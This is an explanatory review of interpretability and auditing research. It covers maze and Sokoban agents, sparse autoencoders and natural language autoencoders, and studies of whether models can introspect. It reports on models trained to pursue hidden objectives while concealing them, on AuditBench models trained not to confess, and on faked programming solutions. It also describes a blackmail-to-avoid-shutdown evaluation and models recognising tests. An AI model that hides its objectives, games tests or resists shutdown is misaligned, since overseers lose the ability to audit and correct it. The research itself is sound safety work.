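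The researchers first tried to predict the network's choices from outside, using about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. Guessing "cheese" every time was right in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right in 82.4 per cent. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which affected the choice even after the researchers allowed for the length of the path. An efficient maze-solver would have no use for that distance, since the line runs through walls. The researchers concluded that seeing cheese nearby triggers the network to pursue it. On this evidence the network has at least two objectives, and which one it follows depends on the layout of the maze.

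About halfway through the network, one layer computes 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Each position in a grid corresponds to a part of the maze. Mini and colleagues compared mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose high values moved with the cheese.

To check that the network uses these 11 channels, they ran it on one maze but replaced the channels' values with those from another. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the swap changed the most probable move at the fork in 11 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in different places, the swap changed the move in 40 per cent. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, although the 11 per cent suggests that they also carry something else.

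In another experiment, the researchers changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations, setting it to 5.5 in channel 55. This often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese, but it worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels was slightly more effective. Moving the real cheese was more effective than either edit, so the network probably has other cheese-tracking parts that the researchers did not find.

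Mini and colleagues had found a record of where the cheese is. A network that avoided cheese would need the same record, and a false signal in it would redirect that network too. They knew that their network approaches cheese because they had watched it do so.

They also computed the difference between the activations with and without cheese, and subtracted it while the network ran. The network then headed for the cheese much less often. But the edit often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which would not change whatever makes the network move towards cheese it detects. Adding the difference had no effect, although one might expect it to strengthen a preference for cheese.

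### Plans in a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained networks to play it from reward alone, without a built-in simulator of the game. The networks played as if they planned ahead, and they solved more levels when they had extra computing time before the first move.

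Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, searched a network of this design for the plan itself. They used linear probes, which are very simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. If a classifier this simple succeeds, the network probably represents the fact in a form that is easy to read. The researchers guessed that the network might record, for each square, the direction in which a box will next leave it, if one ever will, and the direction from which the player will next step onto it. Their probes read only the 32 numbers that a layer held for that square, and predicted both facts far better than probes that read the board directly.

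The predictions form chains of arrows from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The chains grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a longer route replaces one that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the arrows became more accurate during the wait.

They then built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a longer one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the direction they wanted to the start of the long route. Depending on which of the network's three layers they edited, the player took the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, and in a second set of levels it pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent. Random patterns of similar size worked in at most a third of levels.

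*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had already identified a plan that predicted a similar network's moves about 50 steps ahead. It also reported that the network sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), showed without using probes that individual channels hold the plan. For example, a high value in a "down" channel at a square means that a box there will move down. When the researchers erased what 59 such path channels had stored from earlier steps, the rate of solved levels dropped by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

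In the follow-up, the researchers also worked out from the weights how the plan forms. Some weights extend a path one square at a time. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it, and where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The network had trained on 10 by 10 boards, and the researchers used this knowledge to get it to solve a 40 by 40 level, by strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4.

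Hubinger and colleagues had such systems in mind when they wrote about learned objectives in 2019, and Taufeeque and colleagues present theirs as proof that they exist. The evidence for an internal search is strong. Taufeeque and colleagues are more tentative about the search's objective, which they found does not match the training reward. In training, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a long path should be worth less than a short one, but the activations in the path channels do not reflect length. The network usually takes the shorter path because the search advances a few squares at a time and connects the shorter path first. By exploiting this, the researchers made the network take the longer of two routes. Anyone who had seen only ordinary play would have concluded that the network's objective penalises long routes.

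A system's plan is what it is about to do, and its objective is whatever makes it choose that plan over another. The nearest thing to an objective in the Sokoban network is the set of weights that start paths at the targets. The researchers recognised those weights because they knew the rules of the game. Researchers studying a language model have no game board to guide them and may not know what to look for.

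### Sparse autoencoders

In a large language model, as in Smolensky's past-tense network, a concept usually corresponds to a pattern across many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that re-expresses an activation as a sum of a few learned features, many of which a person can label:

h ≈ b + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + f_n·d_n

Here h is the activation and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in this activation. There are usually many more features than numbers in the activation, but almost all the strengths are zero at any one time. To train the tool, researchers collect a large number of activations and adjust the patterns so that the sum comes close to h while using few features. They do this without specifying which concepts to find. Afterwards a person or a language model reads the passages on which a feature is strongest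 and names it, for example "chocolate in recipes".

The features' names are guesses, and a concept that was rare in the autoencoder's training data may get no feature. Features also have the same limitation as the cheese channels. A feature may show that a model represents chocolate while writing a recipe, but not what objective including chocolate serves.

### The auditing game

To test whether such tools can uncover an objective, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. They call a model trained to have a known trait a "model organism". Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built the best-known example for the 2025 paper "Auditing language models for hidden objectives".

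When developers train a chatbot with rewards, the rewards often come from a reward model, a second network that has learned from human ratings which answers people prefer. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot could come to seek high scores even where they are mistaken. Marks and colleagues trained their organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to have this objective.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which reports a later audit of the same organism, describes its two training stages. In the first, the model learned to predict text that included fabricated documents about a fictional University of Oxford study called "Persistent Systematic Biases in RLHF Reward Models". (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training described above.) The study listed 52 preferences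 that all reward models were said to share, ranging from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of answers that advise people to see a doctor.

In the second stage, the model learned, first from example answers and then from rewards, to act on 47 of the 52 biases while concealing that it was doing so. According to a reader's notes on the paper, which are also titled *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the reward training penalised the model for admitting to the biases.

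The builders trained the model to act on 47 biases and held back five others to test whether it had learned a general aim or only 47 habits. According to the same notes, the finished model acted on those five too, though it had only read about them. It also acted on new biases that the researchers described in conversation, and did so more often when the bias concerned reward models.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the organism on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, which has let outsiders study a copy. They report that the copy also has the general aim and hides it from automated questioning. But a forum post on Anthropic's organism, *When are concealment features learned*, reports an experiment with 2,250 generated answers in which the model followed stated preferences equally, whether they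 came from reward models or from other evaluators. If that holds up, "seeks high scores from reward models" is too narrow a description of what the organism learned, and its builders may not fully know its objective even though they know what they trained it on.

In the game, four teams investigated the organism without knowing what its builders had done. Anonymous notes, *Methodology and findings on detecting hidden misalignment in AI models*, list what each team could use:

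| Team | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoders | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no, conversation only | no | no |

The United Nations University (UNU) also reports that three of the four teams succeeded, and it credits sparse autoencoders with linking the model's odd behaviour to the training documents about reward models. They may well have helped, but the third team succeeded without them. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered. No one can rerun the game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

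Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, avoided this by using AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. Their agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the organism's data, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the autoencoder may have been acting as a complicated search engine for incriminating training data. Such a search is useful if someone planted the data, but a model could acquire an objective without any document that describes it.

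### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that would produce readable text without being told what to look for. Their natural language autoencoder is a pair of models that turns an activation into text and the text back into the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers save its activation h at one layer and one token.
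2. The verbaliser receives a fixed instruction with h in place of one of the words, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description. It is a copy of the model cut off at the layer that h came from, and it outputs a list of numbers ĥ as its guess at h.
4. The training software scores the pair by the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.

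The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on this error. The verbaliser outputs text, so it learns from a reward instead, and the reward is higher when the error is lower. In effect, the verbaliser learns to write whatever helps the reconstructor most.

The researchers report the quality of the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

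If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the pair achieves 0.15, the fraction of error removed is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, since the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the scores rose. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries, which alone brings the fraction to 0.3 or 0.4, and then penalise the verbaliser for straying too far from that starting point. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only a little, so most of the information seems to lie in the plain meaning.

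The descriptions can also help change behaviour. In one test, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activations at a single token made it give odd numbers much more often. This comes closer to an objective than the cheese channels do, because the edit changed the incentive. The result is fragile, though, as small changes to the prompt alter the model's answer, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through the public version of the model.

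### Invented details

Descriptions often contain false claims about the text. In one example, the model was reading a rhyme about a man and a carrot, and the description included a quoted line, "Wearing my white jacket", that is not in the rhyme. In another, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description referred by name to a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

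The invented details tend to be on the right subject. Broad claims about the theme are true more often than names or quotations. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are also more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim worsens the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true.

Researchers can make these checks only on claims about the text, which they can read. They have nothing comparable against which to check a claim that the model is trying to mislead a grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions mainly to suggest explanations, which they then test by other means. For instance, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect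 faulty training data, and they found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with answers in the original language.

### An audit without the training data

They also tried the tool on Marks's organism. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text, without the invented Oxford documents. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the organism with different combinations of tools. The agent succeeded if its report established the root cause, which the researchers defined as the organism's knowledge that its odd habits exploit documented biases of reward models. Another model graded the reports, using instructions that two of the researchers had adjusted until its grades matched their own on 22 reports.

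Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that agents with the new tool but without the organism's training data found the root cause in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Agents without the tool succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even when they had other tools for looking inside the network. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found descriptions that attributed the chocolate to known reward-model biases. Some descriptions named the Oxford study.

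Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any combination of tools. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of a reward model's bias. The new tool had an advantage here because its verbaliser began as a copy of the organism, so its weights already contained what the organism had learned from the Oxford documents, even though the verbaliser's later training did not include them.

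An auditor would find the answer in only 15 per cent of runs, and even this depended on a good choice of layer. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the organism had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned particular biases but never reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use and would have to try several.

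Training data, when available, could be a better source. Agents that could search only the text from the organism's first stage often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. For these agents, the new tool added nothing. Agents did worse when they could also search the second-stage data, because they assumed the problem was there.

The test also favoured any method that produces words, because the organism had been trained on many documents that described its motive in English. An agent that learned to run right because the coin was always there has had no such training, and an autoencoder might be unable to describe the agent's goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly worry that a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, may be unable to put the trigger into words.

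### Signs that a model recognises a test

Developers often judge what a model favours by placing it in a staged situation. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test. Opus 4.6 did not write this in one case where it blackmailed no one, but the description of one of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

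To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and classed a response as test-aware if the description of at least one token was test-aware. More than 5 per cent of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. According to Anthropic, the rate was 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. It was under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations with users.

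The measure also moved in the expected direction when the researchers rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, or when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with testing. It is useful for comparisons, but the percentages don't measure how strongly a model suspects a test. In the blackmail scenario, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it suspected a test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

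Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for reading a model's activations rather than asking it afterwards whether it had been in a test, which would take much less work. First, a model that answers a follow-up question can reread the whole conversation and connect clues it had not connected at the time, so its answer may describe a suspicion it has only just formed. The verbaliser has much less information because it receives only a single activation. Second, a follow-up answer depends on the model's honesty, whereas training rewards the verbaliser for describing whatever the activation holds, even if the model would not have disclosed it.

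Both reasons are plausible, but neither rests on a measurement. The verbaliser is a full language model, and its developers accept that it could infer things that the activation does not contain. The invented quotations show that it adds material of its own. Its one clear advantage over a direct question is that nobody has suggested the answer to it. A related tool, the activation oracle, answers specific questions about an activation. The researchers found that rewording a question could shift its scores by 10 per cent.

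### Fifty-six models trained not to confess

One model with one hidden objective is a narrow test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expect. Each model is Llama 3.3 70B with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed.

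The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others from 40,000 documents that described it. After this training the models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess. They collected conversations in which a model had confessed and rewrote its answers to remove the confession. Half of the models learned only from the rewritten answers. The other half also learned from the original confessions, as examples of what to avoid, and became more secretive. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of instilling them and two ways of suppressing confession produced 56 models.

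An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of a run, and the run counted as a success if one of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only hold ordinary conversations with the model. Several other tools also worked without looking inside the network. They let the agent supply the first words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or give the model plain text to continue without the usual chat format. These methods helped only when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for them.

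| What the agent had besides conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tool in the last row is one of five that use the model's activations. The others included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, but not natural language autoencoders. Pushing a model towards honesty backfired because it then often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent investigated them.

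The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same milder training. On the more secretive models, they lowered the rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The agent discovered this through conversation alone in 1 of 16 runs, and seeing features about regulation and government raised that to 8. Supplying the first words of the model's answer, with varied prompts, raised it to 15. In other cases, the agent failed to use the evidence. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats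 of programming contests, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles.

The most secretive of the models trained on conversations were the hardest to audit. The agent identified their behaviour in 22.2 per cent of runs on average, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points. Their training included examples of the behaviour but no documents about it, which makes them more like the CoinRun agent than like Marks's organism. They may still be easier to audit than a model that acquires an objective by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training on one behaviour tends to change a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a tendency that emerges over a long and varied training run could be spread much more thinly across them.

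## Asking the system and comparing its answer with an outsider's guess

If behaviour and activations leave a network's objective unclear, a researcher can ask the network what it optimises. Psychologists have long asked people to explain their own behaviour, with mixed results. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed such experiments in "Telling more than we can know". In one, shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

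Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about why anyone would do such a thing. Outsiders hold the same theories, and when researchers asked them to guess the causes of the behaviour, their guesses were much like the participants' own explanations. Even a correct explanation is no evidence that the person had inside information if an outsider would have given the same one.

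*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) cites several philosophical accounts on which people always learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's. On these accounts, people apply to themselves the theory of mind they use to understand others.

### Standards for a self-report

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives four criteria that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspective. One is accuracy. Models often fail to meet it, for instance by claiming knowledge they lack or denying knowledge they have.

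Another requirement is grounding: the description has to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, since most current language models are transformers. But its description isn't grounded, because it learned the phrase in training and has not inspected its own design.

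Lindsey also requires internality, meaning that the state must influence the description by a route inside the network, not through text the model has already produced. This excludes descriptions inferred from the transcript, such as when a model's own strange replies lead it to report that a user has tricked it into ignoring its safety training.

The remaining criterion, metacognitive representation, is harder to test. Suppose researchers stimulate a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the last word. The sentence is accurate and depends on the internal state, and no earlier output revealed the answer. Yet the network may not have recognised any thought about love until the sentence was complete. Lindsey requires the network to register the state as its own before or while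 describing it. He therefore asks models whether they notice any unexpected thought, because a tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". He accepts that this evidence is indirect and that he has not identified such a representation.

Comșa and Shanahan's looser definition requires only that the report be accurate and causally linked to the state. Their main example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks among a model's probable next tokens. A model has no direct access to this setting. But when they set it low and asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate it, the reply described the model's recent responses as consistent and focused and gave the temperature as "relatively low". At a high setting, the same question produced a muddled reply, including a denial that the model had this parameter. Comșa and Shanahan count a correct estimate as a minimal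 case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the estimate. The estimate fails Lindsey's internality criterion for the same reason. Lindsey's criterion is more useful for deciding whether to ask the model or just read its output.

Privileged access is a separate standard because it compares the model's answer with an outsider's guess. A model might consult an internal state to report that it favours cheap flats, and so meet all of Lindsey's criteria, even though someone reading its recommendations would have guessed this. Conversely, a model might predict its own next word better than any outsider by computing it, without representing anything about itself. Evidence that a model meets one standard can therefore reveal little about whether it meets the other.

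### Carrying the one

Researchers need a record of what a model actually did to show that its explanation is a confabulation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a record for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. The researchers traced which features in the network influenced which others, and found two paths running in parallel. One path estimates the sum at around 92. The other works out that the last digit is 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The two paths then combine to give 95.

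When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That is how schools teach addition, and a person who knew nothing about the network would probably have guessed the same.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do the arithmetic directly. Nothing in that training required the explanation to match the method. The tracing captures only a fraction of the network's computation, even on short prompts, so some carrying could happen in the part the researchers did not see. But the paths they found already produce the right answer without carrying.

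A system's explanation of its own behaviour sometimes includes things it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The account described brainstorming, jotting down phrases, picturing a herd on the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times during revision, which the model could not do. Other parts can be read more charitably. According to the account, the model chose rhyming couplets, and the rhyme in the first two lines did help cause the rhymes in the later ones. But Comșa and Shanahan think the whole account most likely imitates how human writers describe their work, and the claim about reading aloud supports this view.

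Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might provide a better record than an explanation given afterwards. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites later work in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that work tested only one type of hint. Omitting the hint doesn't necessarily make the rest of the reasoning false, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A more serious problem is reasoning that a model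 constructs to fit an answer it already has. Anthropic's researchers saw this when they gave Claude a hard calculation and a wrong suggested answer. The model sometimes worked backwards from the suggestion to find steps that would lead to it.

### Tendencies that nobody described to the model

These failures all concern how a model produced a particular output. Models have done better at describing their general tendencies. In "Tell me about yourself", a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained models on examples of a behaviour, without any description of it. Some models learned to make risky choices and others cautious ones. When asked about themselves, with no examples in view, the models described their acquired tendencies with significant accuracy. In another experiment, models that had learned to write computer code with security flaws produced statements such as "The code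 I write is insecure".

The models could not have copied these answers from the conversation, which did not show their earlier choices, or from an explicit statement in the training data, because no document there described them as risk-seeking.

The models might still have answered correctly without examining their own internal workings. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out that the training that taught the models to make risky choices may also have taught them to describe themselves as risk-seeking. A model uses the same weights to choose a gamble and to finish the sentence "I am the sort of adviser who", so an update that changes one behaviour may change the other. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, similarly suspect that the models' original training text may already have linked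 insecure code with people saying that they write dangerous code.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found what may be a small instance of this. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 500 questions, using randomly generated words as the correct first or second word of each answer. When asked afterwards what its first or second word was likely to be, the model predicted the words more accurately than before, although it had not been trained on that question. The researchers conclude that it had learned to treat the answer to a question as also the answer to questions about its response. They had restricted its output to the 50 possible words, which would make even a weak association visible.

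If the self-description is a by-product of training, it fails the grounding criterion, because the same updates produced both the tendency and the report, and the tendency does not cause the report. The report could still be useful to an auditor while it matches the behaviour, but later training could change the report without changing the behaviour. AuditBench did roughly that by training models with hidden behaviours not to confess.

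### Stating the weights behind a choice

"I take risks" is a crude description, and a model choosing at random between "risky" and "cautious" would be right half the time. Plunkett and colleagues set a harder test by asking models to report how much weight they gave each of several considerations in their decisions.

They worked with GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a condo. The two options in any decision differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and for each character the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100. The character's score for an option was

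score = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_5·x_5

where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value on that attribute, adjusted to a common scale. The character always picked the option with the higher score.

Suppose there are only three attributes, with weights of 60, −20 and 10. An option with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 12 − 18 + 5 = −1. Another with values 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 scores 6 − 2 + 3 = 7, so the character chooses it. The chosen option is worse on the attribute that matters most, but the rejected one has much more of the attribute the character dislikes. The choice alone doesn't reveal any of the three weights, and the training data contained only choices.

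Each model trained on 5,000 choices, 50 by each of the 100 characters. The researchers then had each model make another 5,000 choices between new pairs of options, and used a standard statistical method to estimate the weights that best explained them. The training had mostly worked, since these learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

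In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making a decision as a character such as Macbeth, and to report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They did this ten times for each character and averaged the answers. Since the model never stated a choice in these conversations, it couldn't infer the weights from one. They also put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the preferences, to see how accurately common sense alone could guess the weights.

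| Correlation between reported weights and those the trained model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights (0.54 squared), which is far better than a guess. For the last row of the table, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The trained models' reports account for about 55 per cent of the variation. Plunkett and colleagues report that the best correlation found in people is about 0.80, or 64 per cent of the variation, so the trained models come close to the best human result on this kind of question.

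The extra training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. In this test, the models chose on behalf of 100 new characters, based on what they already assumed those characters would like. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense may contribute more to the accuracy of these reports, since the weights are no longer random and anyone might guess that a character prefers a tasty cereal.

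Plunkett and colleagues state that they did not test whether the models introspect. The use of a character in each prompt is another reason for doubt. A model that reads 50 of Macbeth's choices may learn a fact about Macbeth, as it learns facts about real people, and then use that fact both to choose for him and to describe him. Its report would be about something it had learned rather than its own workings, although the two are hard to distinguish in a network.

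The experiment also could not have revealed privileged access, because the researchers treated the weights they had estimated from behaviour as the truth and scored the models' reports against them. By this measure, an outside analyst who has seen enough of a model's choices is always right. To find out whether a model knows more than an outsider, researchers have to compare its reports with an outsider's guesses.

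### Letting an outsider compete

The outsider can be a second language model. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained the target model and a second model on the same examples of the target's behaviour, then tested how well each predicted that behaviour on kinds of question absent from the training. If the target predicts itself better, it must have some advantage besides those examples.

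The researchers asked models about small properties of their answers. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say "u" when asked for the second character of its response. The researchers also asked models whether their next number in a sequence would be even, or whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking of two business plans. They asked about properties because a model asked to predict its whole answer could simply answer the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

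Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. After 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent on new kinds of question. The outsiders, with the same number and mix of examples, did considerably worse:

| Target | Predicting itself | Outsider | Outsider's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | GPT-4o | 31.8% |
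| GPT-4o | 49.4% | Llama 3.1 70B | 36.6% |

Testing both directions matters because GPT-4o is the more capable model. If accuracy depended only on capability, GPT-4o would have predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2 per cent. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself.

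The trained models could also predict fairly well how often they would give each answer. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70 per cent of the time. On questions like this, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while the outsider's was 21.3. Both had been trained only on the single most likely answer, not on how often each answer occurred.

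In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They trained it on 1,000 answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions asking GPT-4o to predict its own answers. This changed its answers to many other prompts. On those prompts, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and its old ones 21.7 per cent. A model that had memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old answers.

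The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its answer would first compute the answer, "Fuji", and then read off the "u" in later layers. The trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked for the name of the main character in a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review or the length of a response. The explanation fits these failures too, because a network that has to reply at once cannot compose a whole story first.

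Simulation of this sort meets the definition of privileged access, but it is a modest achievement because it predicts what a model would do without explaining why. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can find out what a model would do in a situation by putting it in that situation.

### Comparing a model with its near twin

Song and colleagues think the comparison was unfair to the outsider. Models from different companies differ in their training data and design, so GPT-4o may be bad at predicting Llama just because the two are unalike. Because a model resembles itself more than any other model does, it could predict itself better without any access to itself, just by answering as it naturally would. The fairest outsider is a model almost identical to the target, such as one that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training.

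They tested 21 open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, on their knowledge of English. They could measure this knowledge directly, because a language model assigns a probability to any sentence. For a pair of sentences S_1 and S_2 that differ in one grammatical detail, the model's direct preference is

direct preference = log P(S_1) − log P(S_2)

which is positive when the model finds S_1 more probable. They also asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and measured how strongly it leaned towards each answer. They asked each such question with the sentences in both orders and averaged the results, so that a habit of answering "1" would cancel out.

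If model A has privileged access, its answers should correlate more strongly with its own direct preferences than with model B's, even when B is nearly a copy of A. The researchers calculated the correlation between one model's answers and the other's direct preferences for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. They then tested whether the correlation was stronger when a model was paired with itself than model similarity alone would predict.

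A model's answers matched a near twin's probabilities about as well as its own. After the researchers allowed for similarity between models, the answers matched the model's own probabilities slightly less well than expected. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, although both usually favoured the correct grammar. The results were the same for large models and for a simpler test in which models chose between two possible next words, including in nonsense text where neither word was correct.

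The low correlation alone shows that a model's answers about language are a poor guide to the probabilities with which it produces language. Similarly, in the addition case, the model's account of carrying did not come from the process that produced the sum.

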